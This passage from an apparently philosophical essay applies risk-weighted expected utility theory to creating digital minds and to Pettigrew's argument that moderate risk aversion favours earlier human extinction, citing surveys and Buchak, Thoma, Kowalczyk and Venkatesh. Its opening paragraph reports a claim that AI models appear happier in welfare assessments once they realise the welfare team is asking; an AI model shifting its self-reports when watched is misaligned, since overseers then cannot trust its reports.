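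Newer evidence about actual systems is mixed and hard to interpret. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported in mid-2026 that a Center for AI Safety paper on "functional wellbeing" found larger models to be less happy on its measures, and that the AI company Anthropic had judged its recent models psychologically settled in welfare assessments. The philosopher Jeff Sebo cautioned that the models in the Center's study might only be playing the part of a helpful assistant. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's models look markedly happier once they realise the welfare team is asking.

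None of these sources estimates *q* or the severity ratio. Birnbaum (2026) writes in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* that the field is too young for concrete numbers on scale and tractability, and puts the default welfare of AI systems first in a list of open questions.

### Opinion on waiting

Caviola and Saad also asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. The 65 answers averaged 5.1 on a seven-point scale where 7 meant "definitely good", and only eight people thought it would be bad. The group leaned towards delaying digital minds even though it mostly expected them to do tolerably well.

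Risk aversion could explain this combination, but so could an expectation that waiting would make creation safer. Supporters said that a moratorium would allow time to prepare and have few downsides. Opponents worried that it would delay the integration of safety measures, or that digital minds would then arrive when more was at stake. The person with *p*² abstains when she faces a 1% chance of suffering at a severity ratio of 60. If a delay halves that chance, she values creating at +0.39, the same value an expected-utility maximiser would have assigned before the delay. This is because *p*² has a slope of 2 at *p* = 1, so it roughly doubles the weight on a small chance of suffering, and halving the chance offsets that.

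Support for banning the development of sentient AI varies between surveys. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that, excluding people with no opinion, 66% of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults supported a ban in late 2024, compared with 57% of 1,510 people from the recruitment platform Prolific. A few months earlier, Dreksler and colleagues found that only 31% of their public sample agreed with a government ban and 41% disagreed, although 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems. Among AI researchers, 17% agreed with the statement about developers and 59% disagreed.

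We can't infer *q* or a risk function from these figures. A person may oppose creation because she thinks digital suffering is likely or because she is averse to small chances of it. She may also oppose it for reasons unrelated to the digital minds' welfare. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it.

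### Comparing the ranges

It seems reasonable for informed people's estimates of *q* to range from 0.1% to 10%. For the bad outcome to occur, digital minds would have to fare badly on balance, people would have to fail to correct this, and the population would have to become astronomically large. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) compares attempts to calculate the probability that a system is conscious to the Drake Equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying uncertain factors. An estimate of *q* would have the same weakness. If two people differ by a factor of three at each of the three steps, always in the same direction, their estimates of *q* differ by a factor of 27. Caviola and Saad's specialists and forecasters already differed by more than a factor of three on the single question of whether digital minds will exist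 by 2040.

The next table compares the effect of that range with the effect of the choice of risk function. The first column of figures shows how much the weight on suffering grows when a person raises her estimate of its probability from 0.1% to 10%. The second shows how many times more weight she gives suffering than an expected-utility maximiser does when both put its probability at 0.1%.

| Risk function | Effect of raising q from 0.1% to 10% | Effect of the function at q = 0.1% |
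|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | × 100 | × 1 |
| p^2.5 | × 93 | × 2.5 |
| Odds | × 72 | × 5 |
| Average measured function | × 20 | × 9 |
| Root | × 3.4 | × 160 |

For someone choosing between expected utility, *p*^2.5 and the odds function, the estimate of *q* matters far more than the choice of function. Even a tenfold disagreement about *q* outweighs the difference between the least and most cautious of the three. This depends on the slopes being small as well as finite, since *p*^100 has a finite slope of 100.

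The root function reverses the comparison. A person who uses it gives suffering a weight of 16% if she thinks its chance is 0.1% and 55% if she thinks it is 10%, so at most severity ratios better evidence about *q* would do little to change her mind. With the average function that Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis implies, uncertainty about *q* and the choice of risk function both matter. That function's slope is also infinite at certainty, but it steepens more gradually.

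The severity ratio, *S*/*B*, also belongs in the comparison. The condition for abstaining is approximately *s* × *q* × (1 + *S*/*B*) > 1, so a tenfold error in any of the three factors changes the product equally. If one person thinks suffering would be twice as bad as flourishing is good and another thinks it would be two hundred times as bad, their values for the last factor differ 67-fold. This is again much larger than the fivefold difference between slopes of 1 and 5.

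### Doubt about the estimate itself

REU requires a precise probability for every outcome. A person who is unsure of *q* can still use it if she can say how unsure she is. If she thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure, she can take their average, 5.05%. Her break-even severity ratio is then 18.8 under expected utility and 9.2 under *p*².

But a person may have no idea how to divide her confidence between the two figures. Economists call this *ambiguity*, and Buchak's formula doesn't cover it. More evidence may not remove it either. Dreksler and colleagues' respondents gave a median confidence of only about 50% in their own forecasts, and a median chance of 60% that we could tell if an AI system had subjective experience.

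She needs a further rule, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the risk function. Suppose she will say only that *q* is between 0.1% and 10%. One rule is to use the most pessimistic figure, 10%. An expected-utility maximiser who does this abstains above a severity ratio of 9, which makes her more cautious than someone who uses the odds function and settles on 1%, whose break-even ratio is 19.8. Another rule is to reach a verdict only when every figure in the range supports it. With *p*², she would then create if the severity ratio is below 4.3, abstain if it is above 499, and have no verdict in between.

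## The argument that risk aversion favours an empty future

Someone might decline to create digital minds because the worst outcome is so bad. Pettigrew argues that the same reasoning applies to humanity, whose future could also go terribly wrong. On his model, a moderately risk-averse person who cares about the total of pleasure and pain should prefer that humanity die out soon.

Pettigrew is challenging longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives people lead in it. Longtermists usually argue that such work has a higher expected value than anything else we could do with the same money. Pettigrew grants their account of what is good and their optimism about the future, and changes only the decision rule. He says that he is not arguing for hastening extinction.

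### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given some attitudes that belong to the chooser and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is REU.
3. In moral choices, a person should use her own probabilities and her own risk function, as long as they are rational and reasonable, but her utilities must measure what is morally good.
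4. Given our present evidence, a moderately risk-averse person who chooses in this way gets the highest REU by supporting earlier extinction.

It follows that supporting earlier extinction is the morally right choice for anyone who is moderately risk-averse. (A second version takes the risk function from the people affected, which extends the conclusion to choosers who aren't risk-averse.)

The first three premises rest on the idea that consequentialism ranks outcomes but doesn't tell us how to choose between uncertain ways of reaching them. Longtermists fill this gap with expected utility, but Pettigrew thinks that if rationality permits other attitudes to risk, there is no obvious moral reason to forbid them. In a later blog post, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), he sums up his case by calling extinction "the less risky option". Whether extinction is less risky depends on the fourth premise,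 which in turn depends on numbers.

### Four futures

Pettigrew imagines a donor with a large sum to give away and four ways the future could go. In the long happy future, humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time, living with extraordinary pleasure and fulfilment. The long miserable future is as long and as populous, but nearly everyone suffers without relief, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. The middling future covers outcomes that are good but not great, such as a long mediocre history or a short happy one. In the fourth, humanity goes extinct within a century.

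One unit of value is a year of human life at the level of the long happy future, so that future is worth 10¹⁹ units. Pettigrew assumes that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good (a severity ratio of 1), so the miserable future is worth −10¹⁹ units. The table gives his values and probabilities, with the weights that *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5 produces.

| Future | Value | Probability | Value × probability | Weight under p^1.5 | Value × weight |
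|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.985 | 9.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Extinction | 10⁴ | 10⁻² | 100 | 0.015 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | −10¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.5 × 10¹² |

Pettigrew assumes that the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one. He follows longtermists, who tend to assume this because average well-being has risen so much over the past thousand years.

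The donor can do nothing or give to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand", but his formulas use 10⁻⁵.) The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

Under expected utility, the Happy Future Fund is far better than saving a hundred young children from a fatal disease. The fund adds about a billion units of expected value, whereas saving the children adds around seven thousand years of life.

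Under *p*^1.5 the order reverses. The happy future's weight is 316 times smaller than its probability, while the miserable future's weight is 1.5 times its probability. So although the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, it gets only about a fifth of the weight. Giving to the Quiet End Foundation makes each of the three non-extinction futures less likely by about one part in 99,000. The donor loses 4.8 million units through the happy future and 1.5 million through the middling one, but gains 15.2 million through the miserable one. Her net gain is about 8.9 million units, so she prefers to hasten extinction.

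We can find the power at which the verdict turns. For a risk function *p*ᵏ and a small shift, hastening extinction wins when

$$10^{19}\,(10^{-5})^{k} + 10^{11}\,(0.99)^{k} < 10^{19} \times 10^{-7}$$

which holds when *k* is above about 1.41. Without the middling future the condition would simply be 5*k* > 7, or *k* > 1.4. This is not an extreme attitude. Someone with *k* = 1.41 values an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird at about 38, while someone at Buchak's suggested limit of reasonable risk aversion values it at about 17.

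### Pettigrew's tests

Pettigrew also raises the probability of extinction from one in a hundred to one in fifty, the forecast on the website Metaculus in August 2022, and to one in six, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate. For any power of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation wins at these and all other probabilities of extinction. It also wins when the charities can change that probability by as little as one in ten million or as much as one in a hundred.

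The verdict is less secure if the happy future contains goods with no counterpart in the miserable one. Great art and science might have value beyond the pleasure that people take in them, and their absence from the miserable future would only be neutral. Pettigrew finds that with *p*^1.5 the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead if such goods multiply the value of the happy future by up to about 2.5, and with *p*^1.6 by up to about 8. (The condition above, adjusted for the extra value, gives slightly higher limits of 2.85 and 9.0.)

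In Pettigrew's last test, both charities can spend part of the money on improving the future in case there is one. In effect, this makes the happy future about twice as likely and the miserable one *n* times less likely. With the risk function *p*^1.5, the Happy Future Fund takes the lead almost at once as *n* rises. With *p*^1.7, the Quiet End Foundation leads until *n* is nearly 5, and with *p*² it still leads at 9. He accepts that the ranking here becomes very sensitive to the degree of risk aversion.

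The verdict also depends on the probability of misery, for which there is little evidence. With *p*^1.5, it flips if the long miserable future has a probability below about one in 24 million, instead of one in ten million. At one in 200 million, the value of the middling future would outweigh the misery, so *k* would have to be about 69 before the verdict favoured extinction.

### Why a likely good outcome changes the verdict

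Flourishing is likely in the simple gamble on digital minds, unlike in Pettigrew's. When *q* is 1%, *p*^1.5 reduces the weight on flourishing only from 0.99 to 0.985. The break-even severity ratio is about 66, so a person with this risk function creates digital minds unless suffering would be more than about 66 times as bad as flourishing would be good. At Pettigrew's own ratio of 1, she values creating them at 0.97, compared with 0.98 for an expected-utility maximiser. The same person could therefore give money to the Quiet End Foundation and approve the creation of digital minds.

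The verdict in Pettigrew's model comes mainly from the tiny weight that a power function gives to unlikely good outcomes, and less from the extra weight it gives to the worst outcome. If the happy future were weighted by its actual probability, it would contribute 10¹⁴ units, far more than the 1.5 × 10¹² that misery takes away.

### When the systems probably feel nothing

Some choices about digital minds do resemble Pettigrew's. Suppose a company could build an enormous number of AI systems. There is a 98.9% chance that the systems would feel nothing, a 1% chance that they would be digital minds and flourish, and a 0.1% chance that they would be digital minds and suffer. Suppose also that suffering is exactly as bad as flourishing is good, so that these outcomes are worth 0, 1 and −1 respectively.

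The expected utility of creating them is 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, so the expected-utility maximiser goes ahead. A person with *p*ᵏ abstains when

$$0.01^{k} < 1 - 0.999^{k}$$

which happens from *k* of about 1.42. With *p*^1.5, flourishing gets a weight of 0.001 and suffering 0.0015, so creating is worth −0.0005. When flourishing had a 99% chance and suffering was no worse than flourishing was good, abstaining took a *k* of about 69.

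If the unfeeling systems would be useful, we should count their usefulness too. With *p*^1.5, a benefit worth a two-thousandth of the value of flourishing is enough to make creating worthwhile. If flourishing means trillions of happy lives, though, that benefit would have to be worth billions of them.

A person whose risk function is *p*^1.5 has another problem. If she learns that the systems would definitely have experiences, the chance of flourishing is 10 in 11. She then values creating them at 0.73 and goes ahead. If she learns that they would feel nothing, she is indifferent between creating them and abstaining. Yet she abstains while she doesn't know whether they would be sentient, even though neither answer would make her prefer abstaining. The same is true for every power between 1.42 and about 7.3.

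The reversal makes research on AI consciousness look harmful to her. She can foresee that she would create the systems if a test showed that they would have experiences. She would therefore turn down even a free and perfectly reliable test, unless she could commit beforehand to not creating them, just as the agent in the Allais example pays to avoid the news.

Pettigrew's donor is in the same position. If she knew that humanity's future would be long, the odds would be 100 to 1 that it would be happy, and she would prefer survival to extinction unless *k* was about 70 or more. If she knew it would be middling, she would also prefer survival, which would be worth 10¹¹ units against 10⁴ for extinction. She favours extinction only because she doesn't know which of these futures to expect.

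### The shape of the risk function near zero

All of Pettigrew's tests use power functions, which are almost flat near *p* = 0. Convexity doesn't require that. The odds function, for example, has a slope of one fifth at 0, so it never gives a good outcome less than a fifth of the weight of its probability. When the good and bad outcomes are both unlikely and equally large, and everything else is worth about 0, a risk function with finite slopes above zero at both ends favours the safe option roughly when

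$$\frac{\text{slope at certainty}}{\text{slope at } 0} > \frac{\text{probability of the good outcome}}{\text{probability of the bad outcome}}$$

The right-hand side is 100 in Pettigrew's model and 10 for the systems that probably feel nothing. The next table applies this to the convex functions compared earlier, which all pass through (½, ⅙), and to the average function measured in experiments. The last column gives the break-even severity ratio for the doubtful systems.

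| Risk function | Slope at certainty ÷ slope at 0 | Pettigrew's donor | Break-even ratio, doubtful systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | prevents extinction | 10 |
| Two-piece | 5 | prevents extinction | 2.0 |
| Exponential | 25 | prevents extinction | 0.41 |
| Odds | 25 | prevents extinction | 0.40 |
| Root | infinite | hastens extinction | 0.016 |
| Power, p^2.585 | infinite | hastens extinction | 0.0026 |
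| p^1.5 | infinite | hastens extinction | 0.67 |
| Average measured function | undefined | prevents extinction | 4.5 |

The five functions that treat a coin flip alike are all much more cautious about coin flips than *p*^1.5, but under three of them the donor should still prevent extinction. So the fourth premise is true of moderately risk-averse people with power functions, but not of moderately risk-averse people in general. The person with the average measured function also supports the Happy Future Fund, because she overweights small chances of both the best and the worst outcomes, and the best outcome, a happy future, is the more likely of the two.

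When flourishing was likely and suffering had a probability of 1%, the root function was by far the most cautious. For the doubtful systems, the power function *p*^2.585 is more cautious than the root function. Someone who used it would abstain even if suffering were only one three-hundredth as bad as flourishing would be good. A limit on the slope at certainty would not rule this out, because its slope there is only 2.585. A limit on how flat the function can be near 0 would be needed, and Buchak's judgement about the two halves of a gamble doesn't supply one.

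### A world without digital minds still has people in it

Pettigrew restricts his model to human pleasure and pain, but he considers what happens if artificial minds count as well. Multiplying the values of all four futures by the same factor doesn't affect REU comparisons. But if the artificial minds don't exist yet, there won't be many of them in the future where humanity soon dies out. They add to the good in the happy and middling futures and to the bad in the miserable one, while the value of extinction stays the same. Pettigrew points out that this widens the gap between the two charities in favour of the Quiet End Foundation.

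If artificial minds make the happy, middling and miserable futures a thousand times larger in value, more is at stake, but the power at which the verdict switches to extinction is still about 1.41. The larger values therefore don't mean that more people should support extinction. A higher probability of misery would lower that power, and Pettigrew gives a reason to expect one. People may go on discounting the suffering of beings unlike themselves, and artificial minds could end up like factory-farmed animals, whose well-being has fallen sharply as their numbers have grown. If the miserable future is ten times as likely as he first assumed, the power falls to about 1.2.

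Abstaining from creating digital minds is still a different choice from ending humanity. Someone who abstains leaves existing people and animals alive, with whatever future they would otherwise have had. She can also change her mind later, for instance once she better understands what makes a system suffer. Extinction is permanent, and it prevents both the good and the bad that human lives would have contained.

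Refusing to create digital minds and favouring an empty future do not always go together. With *q* at 1% and a severity ratio of 25, someone with the odds function refuses to create digital minds, since her break-even ratio is 19.8, but in Pettigrew's model she gives to the Happy Future Fund. Someone with *p*^1.5 creates digital minds but does not give to the Fund. If we counted the whole future, abstaining would not guarantee the 0 it gets in the simple model, because human history could still turn out miserable. Ending humanity might not produce an empty future either, because digital minds might remain if advanced AI caused the extinction.

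### Improving the future instead

Pettigrew's donor has few options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that she could work directly on things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. They argue that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to move any given amount of probability from the miserable future to the middling and happy futures than to extinction.

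The middling and happy futures are both better than extinction, so by stochastic dominance no increasing risk function can favour moving the probability to extinction instead.

The guarantee is not worth much by itself, though. With *p*^1.5, moving one chance in 100 million from the miserable future to extinction is worth about 150 billion units. Moving it to the happy future instead is worth about half a billion units more, and moving it to the middling future only about 1,500 more. The risk-averse donor cares mainly about making the miserable future less likely, so she would still choose to hasten extinction if that did so at a much lower cost.

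On Pettigrew's numbers, raising the probability of extinction is a very inefficient way to prevent a miserable future. Raising it by one in 100,000 lowers the probability of misery by only about one in a trillion, because most of the futures it cuts short would have been middling. A project that improved the future directly would match the Quiet End Foundation if it lowered the probability of misery by about six in ten trillion, a relative reduction of one part in 170,000. It would be surprising if a donor with that much influence over extinction couldn't manage this. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge, however, that threats of a miserable future are hard to eliminate and could return in the long run.

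They also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction without making misery more likely. People want children, and the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement concedes that his aim would need complete compliance and no accidents. The realistic methods are violent or reckless, such as burning fossil fuels to set off catastrophic climate change, building weapons for a great-power war, or racing towards dangerous AI. Each could leave people alive in a damaged world. Under *p*^1.5, the Quiet End Foundation loses its advantage if it adds just one unit of probability to the long miserable future for every 17 million it adds to extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh grant that earlier extinction might be better than later extinction if those were the only choices, but they argue that "they are not our options".

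For digital minds, safer creation offers the same way out only when compared with riskier creation. Moving probability from suffering to flourishing, or to feeling nothing, improves the gamble under every increasing risk function. But in the simple model abstaining, unlike the Quiet End Foundation, removes all probability of suffering, so no dominance argument favours safer creation over abstaining. Safer creation is better than abstaining only if it brings the risk of suffering below the person's own threshold.

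For the doubtful systems, how far the chance of suffering must fall before a risk-averse person would create them depends heavily on the power in the risk function. With *p*^1.5, it must fall from 0.1% to below 0.067%. With *p*² it must fall below 0.005%, and with *p*^2.5 below 0.0004%. It is often easier to raise the chance of flourishing instead. If the chance of suffering stays at 0.1%, someone with *p*² would create the systems once the chance of flourishing passes 4.5%, and someone with *p*^2.5 once it passes 9.1%. A developer trying to satisfy these people might therefore do better to build systems that would clearly have good experiences than to keep reducing an already small risk.

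If others are going to create digital minds anyway, abstaining no longer removes all the risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that under REU, a cautious person may not value the chance to stop them. In their example, two planets each have a civilisation, and there is a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth 100 each. Someone with the risk function *p*² values each planet's gamble at −2, so she would rather the planet were empty. Humanity can die out now, or it can wait for a 50% chance of developing the technology to reach the other planet and extinguish civilisation there. Dying out now has an REU of −2 and waiting has an REU of −15.5, so she prefers that humanity die out now.

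Waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets end up empty, and this takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. The arithmetic is the same for a developer with the risk function *p*² who could either quit the field now or stay for an even chance of being able to stop a rival from taking such a gamble with digital minds, so she would quit. Someone whose aim was to prevent suffering would stay, since staying cuts the chance of dystopia from 30% to 15%. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that wanting to avoid great suffering is importantly different from wanting to avoid great risks.

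### A reductio, but of what

Pettigrew expects many readers, though not all, to treat his argument as a reductio. They would find its conclusion absurd and so reject the consequentialism or the axiology (the account of which outcomes are better than which) that longtermists rely on. He remains agnostic.

It is hard to avoid the argument's conclusion by changing the axiology. The existence of intelligent beings might be good in itself, which would add value even to the miserable future. Pettigrew answers that such beings matter for what they can do, such as loving one another and making art and science, and in the miserable future they never do these things. We might instead appeal to people's strong desire for humanity to continue. But Pettigrew thinks they want it to continue in a way that is good on balance, and the miserable future frustrates that desire for nearly everyone. He says the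 same about any duty to past generations who made sacrifices for us.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reads Pettigrew's argument as casting doubt on the practice of setting priorities by combining a theory of population ethics with a theory of decision and accepting whatever conclusion follows.

Some will blame REU because expected utility favours preventing extinction in the same model, but it does so only because Pettigrew assumed that happiness is a hundred times more likely than misery. If the two long futures were equally likely and misery were slightly worse than happiness is good, expected utility would recommend extinction too. Anyone who finds that recommendation absurd whatever the probabilities has reason to object to both rules. REU also has a problem that expected utility lacks: the donor favours extinction even though she would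 prefer survival if she learned that the future would be long, and also if she learned that it would be middling.

I think the weakest point is the fourth premise. It depends on a risk function that gives almost no weight to small chances of great good, and on a one-in-ten-million chance of misery that could easily be several times too high. A longtermist who rejects that premise can keep her consequentialism, her axiology and a good deal of risk aversion.

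The parallel argument about digital minds is harder to turn into a reductio, because it isn't absurd to decline to build systems that probably feel nothing when there is a small chance that they would suffer. Someone with the risk function *p*^1.5 can accept that conclusion, but she has to explain why she would build the systems as soon as she was sure they could feel.

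## Whose attitude to risk should count

Everyone in the examples so far, including the donor choosing between the two charities, has used her own risk function. But any digital minds she creates will have to live with the result, and they might be more or less cautious than she is. The second version of Pettigrew's argument takes the risk function from the people affected. If that is the right approach, the verdict on creating digital minds shouldn't depend on the chooser's own attitude to risk. The approach is difficult to apply here because nobody can consult minds that don't exist yet.

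Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) introduces the general problem with a choice between two treatments for a life-threatening condition. The first is certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does not shorten it. The average loss is smaller with the second (1.8 years), but a patient with a power risk function *p*ᵏ prefers the first if *k* is above about 1.12. A relative deciding for the patient could therefore know exactly how much she values each year and still not know which treatment to choose. He might be permitted to use any rational attitude to risk, including his own, or morality might require one particular attitude from anyone who chooses for others, or he might have to defer to the patient's attitude.

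### Buchak's default

Buchak thinks that when we choose for someone else, we should defer to their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume that they have the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. She calls this the *Risk Principle* and first stated it in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), as part of an argument that the interests of the worse off matter more than those of the better off.

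The aim is to choose so that the other person can't fault us if things go badly. If we used the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, he can't complain that we gave too little weight to avoiding the bad result, because no reasonable person would have given it more. If we used his own attitude, he would have given it the same weight.

He might still complain that we were too cautious and deprived him of the chance of something very good. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why this complaint should count for less, since nothing in decision theory suggests that it should, and appeals instead to ordinary practice. A carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts aren't working needs every passenger's permission to drive them in that car. She doesn't need their permission to arrive late because she was fixing the belts, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to ride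 without belts. Choosing ice cream for a friend is different because there is no default flavour, so a vague memory that he once picked vanilla is reason enough to get him vanilla.

We could instead use the typical attitude of people of his age or nationality. Buchak isn't sure whether this is justified, but she thinks her principle can accommodate it. If such facts give us knowledge of his attitude, we may act on them. Otherwise, the cautious default applies.

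We know even less about people who will live in the future. Buchak doesn't think we can treat present people as a representative sample of them, because we have no good reason to think their attitudes to risk will be like ours. They also haven't authorised us to decide for them. She concludes that when the largest effects of a decision fall on a large group of future individuals, we should give the worse consequences proportionally much more weight than the better ones. She calls this the *Future Risk-Avoidance Principle*.

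The interests of present people still count. In Buchak's climate example, drastic warming would be a tenth as bad for them as for future people, so they favour the industrious policy. Compared with the precautionary policy, it gives a risk-neutral present person 435 more units of expected utility, but it costs a future person 516 units of REU if we assign them the risk function *p*^2.5. If the two groups are the same size and we add these figures, the precautionary policy wins narrowly, and it wins by more if there are more future people. Buchak doesn't commit to a way of combining preferences, but she holds that future people's preference for precaution must prevail because they have more at stake and are at least as numerous.

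Digital minds would also be future individuals, and most of the effects of creating them would fall on the minds themselves. So under Buchak's principle, a developer would have to set aside her own risk function. How cautious she would have to be depends on which risk functions are reasonable, and the judgement about coin flips doesn't settle that.

In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) linked taking risks for another person to distributing benefits and burdens across people. Thoma discusses a similar proposal that Buchak made in 2021, on which a person's possible future selves are like a group of people with competing claims, and we should favour the worst off. This might explain the asymmetry between the two complaints. But Thoma points out that if concern for the worst-off future self justifies caution, it seems to do so even when we know that the person would rather take the risk, and in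 that case Buchak tells us to defer to them.

Caution may also be the wrong default when every option is bad. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for someone else even if its expected utility is lower. She finds this easiest to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. Thoma explains that the gamble may be the person's only chance of a minimally decent life. This argument doesn't help a developer who wants to create digital minds, since abstaining leaves no mind in a bad position, but it could matter to someone considering a risky repair for digital minds that are already suffering.

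### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew thinks Buchak's principle is on the right lines but too strong. He imagines eight climbers roped together on a snow-covered mountain. The leader reaches a stretch where the rope no longer protects them, so if she falls, they will all fall and be badly injured. The weather is changing and she has no time to consult the others. She knows that they all agree about how good it would be to reach the summit and how bad it would be to get hurt. But three are risk-averse enough to want to go down, while the other five want to go on. Pettigrew thinks she should go down.

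Pettigrew doesn't give the cautious a veto, though. A government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people think the dangers outweigh the benefits. He also objects to using the most cautious reasonable attitude whenever we don't know someone's attitude to risk. We might have excellent evidence that an acquaintance likes taking risks, with only a one-in-a-million chance that he would refuse the risk in question. Even if he would have refused it, Pettigrew thinks it would be strange for the acquaintance to fault a choice based on such good evidence.

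Pettigrew's last restriction is that the principle should apply only when there is a risk of harm. Someone planning a holiday for herself and a cautious friend may choose Bucharest, which will be either good or wonderful, over Budapest, which is sure to be very good.

His amended principle tells the chooser to combine the attitudes of the people she might harm and to give extra weight to the more risk-averse ones. Pettigrew leaves the exact method open, but suggests a weighted average as an example:

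$$R_G(p) = \lambda_1 R_1(p) + \dots + \lambda_n R_n(p)$$

Here $R_1$ to $R_n$ are the individuals' risk functions. The weights λ add up to 1, and more risk-averse people have larger weights.

Suppose the eight climbers must decide whether to create digital minds that have a 1% chance of suffering. The three cautious climbers have the risk function *p*², which gives a break-even severity ratio of 49.3, and the other five are risk-neutral, which gives 99. If everyone counts equally, the group's ratio is about 72. If each cautious climber counts double, it is about 64.

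An average of convex functions is always convex, whereas the function that takes the lowest reasonable value at each point may not be. But when suffering is very unlikely, a few people with steep risk functions can still determine the verdict, because the group's weight on suffering is the average of its members' weights. Suppose 99% of a population maximises expected utility, 1% has the root function, and everyone counts equally. At a one-in-a-million chance of suffering, the group's break-even ratio is about 3,770, compared with 999,999 without the 1%. Giving cautious people more weight would lower the ratio further.

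When the chooser doesn't know which population her decision will affect, Pettigrew asks her to find the combined attitude to risk of each possible population and then combine those, taking account of how likely each population is but again favouring the more cautious ones. He expects the resulting attitude to be quite risk-averse, since most people are risk-averse now and will probably remain so. On his numbers, even a risk-neutral donor should therefore hasten extinction.

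The verdict depends on what kind of risk aversion people have. Under the average risk function that Imai and colleagues found in experiments, the donor should prevent extinction. If future people are like the average participant, the verdict depends entirely on how much extra weight cautious people receive.

### Whether other people's attitudes matter

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should take other people's attitudes to risk into account, except perhaps when we act as their legal proxies or elected representatives. Buchak holds that someone's attitude to risk is only her own judgement about how to pursue her goals. If so, it isn't part of what is good for her, and we therefore have little reason to follow it when we act in her interests.

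Thoma makes a similar point about the two treatments, using a case where the relative chooses the risky one for a cautious patient, who is lucky and loses no years. If attitudes to risk are merely instrumental, the patient got everything she wanted. Thoma compares such attitudes to a habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces, which a friend who shops for you has no duty to copy. Other decision theorists think that people value safety for its own sake. On that view, the relative deprived the patient of something she valued, and the usual reasons for deferring to her values also apply to her attitude to risk. A defender of Buchak could still argue that a person's attitude to risk is part of her identity and that respect for her autonomy requires us to honour it. Thoma doubts that such arguments will succeed.

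Even if other people's attitudes matter, we would need a reason to favour the cautious ones. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe two approaches that are more even-handed. We could average all the reasonable attitudes, or we could rank one option above another only if every reasonable attitude does. Suppose the reasonable risk functions are expected utility and the two-piece, power, exponential and odds functions. At a 1% chance of suffering, the average gives a break-even severity ratio of about 36. Under the unanimity rule, we should create if the ratio is below 19.8 and abstain if it is above 99, with no verdict in between. Under Buchak's default, we should abstain whenever the ratio is above 19.8.

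Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that most people will want the lead climber to turn back. But they think the natural explanation is that she has a duty not to impose significant risks of harm on people who haven't consented, and they support this with two cases. A doctor may perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average if the patient agrees to it, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. It is also fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of the equivalent in cash without finding out how cautious he is. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, and would seem to forbid the raffle ticket too if he didn't restrict it to harms. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that such a duty fits people's intuitions better, not that it exists.

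If there is a duty of this kind, a developer might have to abstain from creating digital minds whatever anyone's risk function is, because she can't ask a mind for consent before it exists. Parents can't get their children's consent beforehand either, so anyone who uses the duty to argue against creating digital minds has to explain why it doesn't also rule out having children.

Buchak's case for the asymmetry rests on ordinary practice, but the evidence about how people choose for others gives it little support. Thoma cites a meta-analysis which found that people's predictions of what others would choose are only weakly related to what they choose for them. People are sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves, and sometimes less. In *Risk taking on behalf of others*, Cappelen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) studied a representative panel in Norway and found that participants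 gave more weight to their own risk preferences than to those they believed others had. People may, however, fail to choose for others as they should.

### When the choice decides which attitudes will exist

The people affected by a decision may have different attitudes to risk depending on what we choose. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example "Earlier or Later?", a woman could have a child in her turbulent twenties. This child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up risk-averse and wanting stability. Or she could wait until her stable thirties and have a different child, who would certainly have a merely satisfied life but would grow up risk-seeking and despising stability.

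Let the very happy life be worth 10, the very unhappy life −6 and the satisfied life 2. If we use *p*² for the risk-averse child, the gamble is worth −2. If we use the square root for the risk-seeking child, it is worth about 5.3. If the woman has the first child, the only person affected prefers a certain 2 to the gamble, so she should have waited. If she waits, the only person affected prefers the gamble, so she should have had a child earlier. Whatever she does will be wrong, and she can't work out what to do without knowing what she will do.

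A standard remedy for similar puzzles about choices that change a person's preferences is to judge each option only by the attitudes that would exist if we took it. The first child's prospects are then worth −2 and the second child's 2, so the woman should wait.

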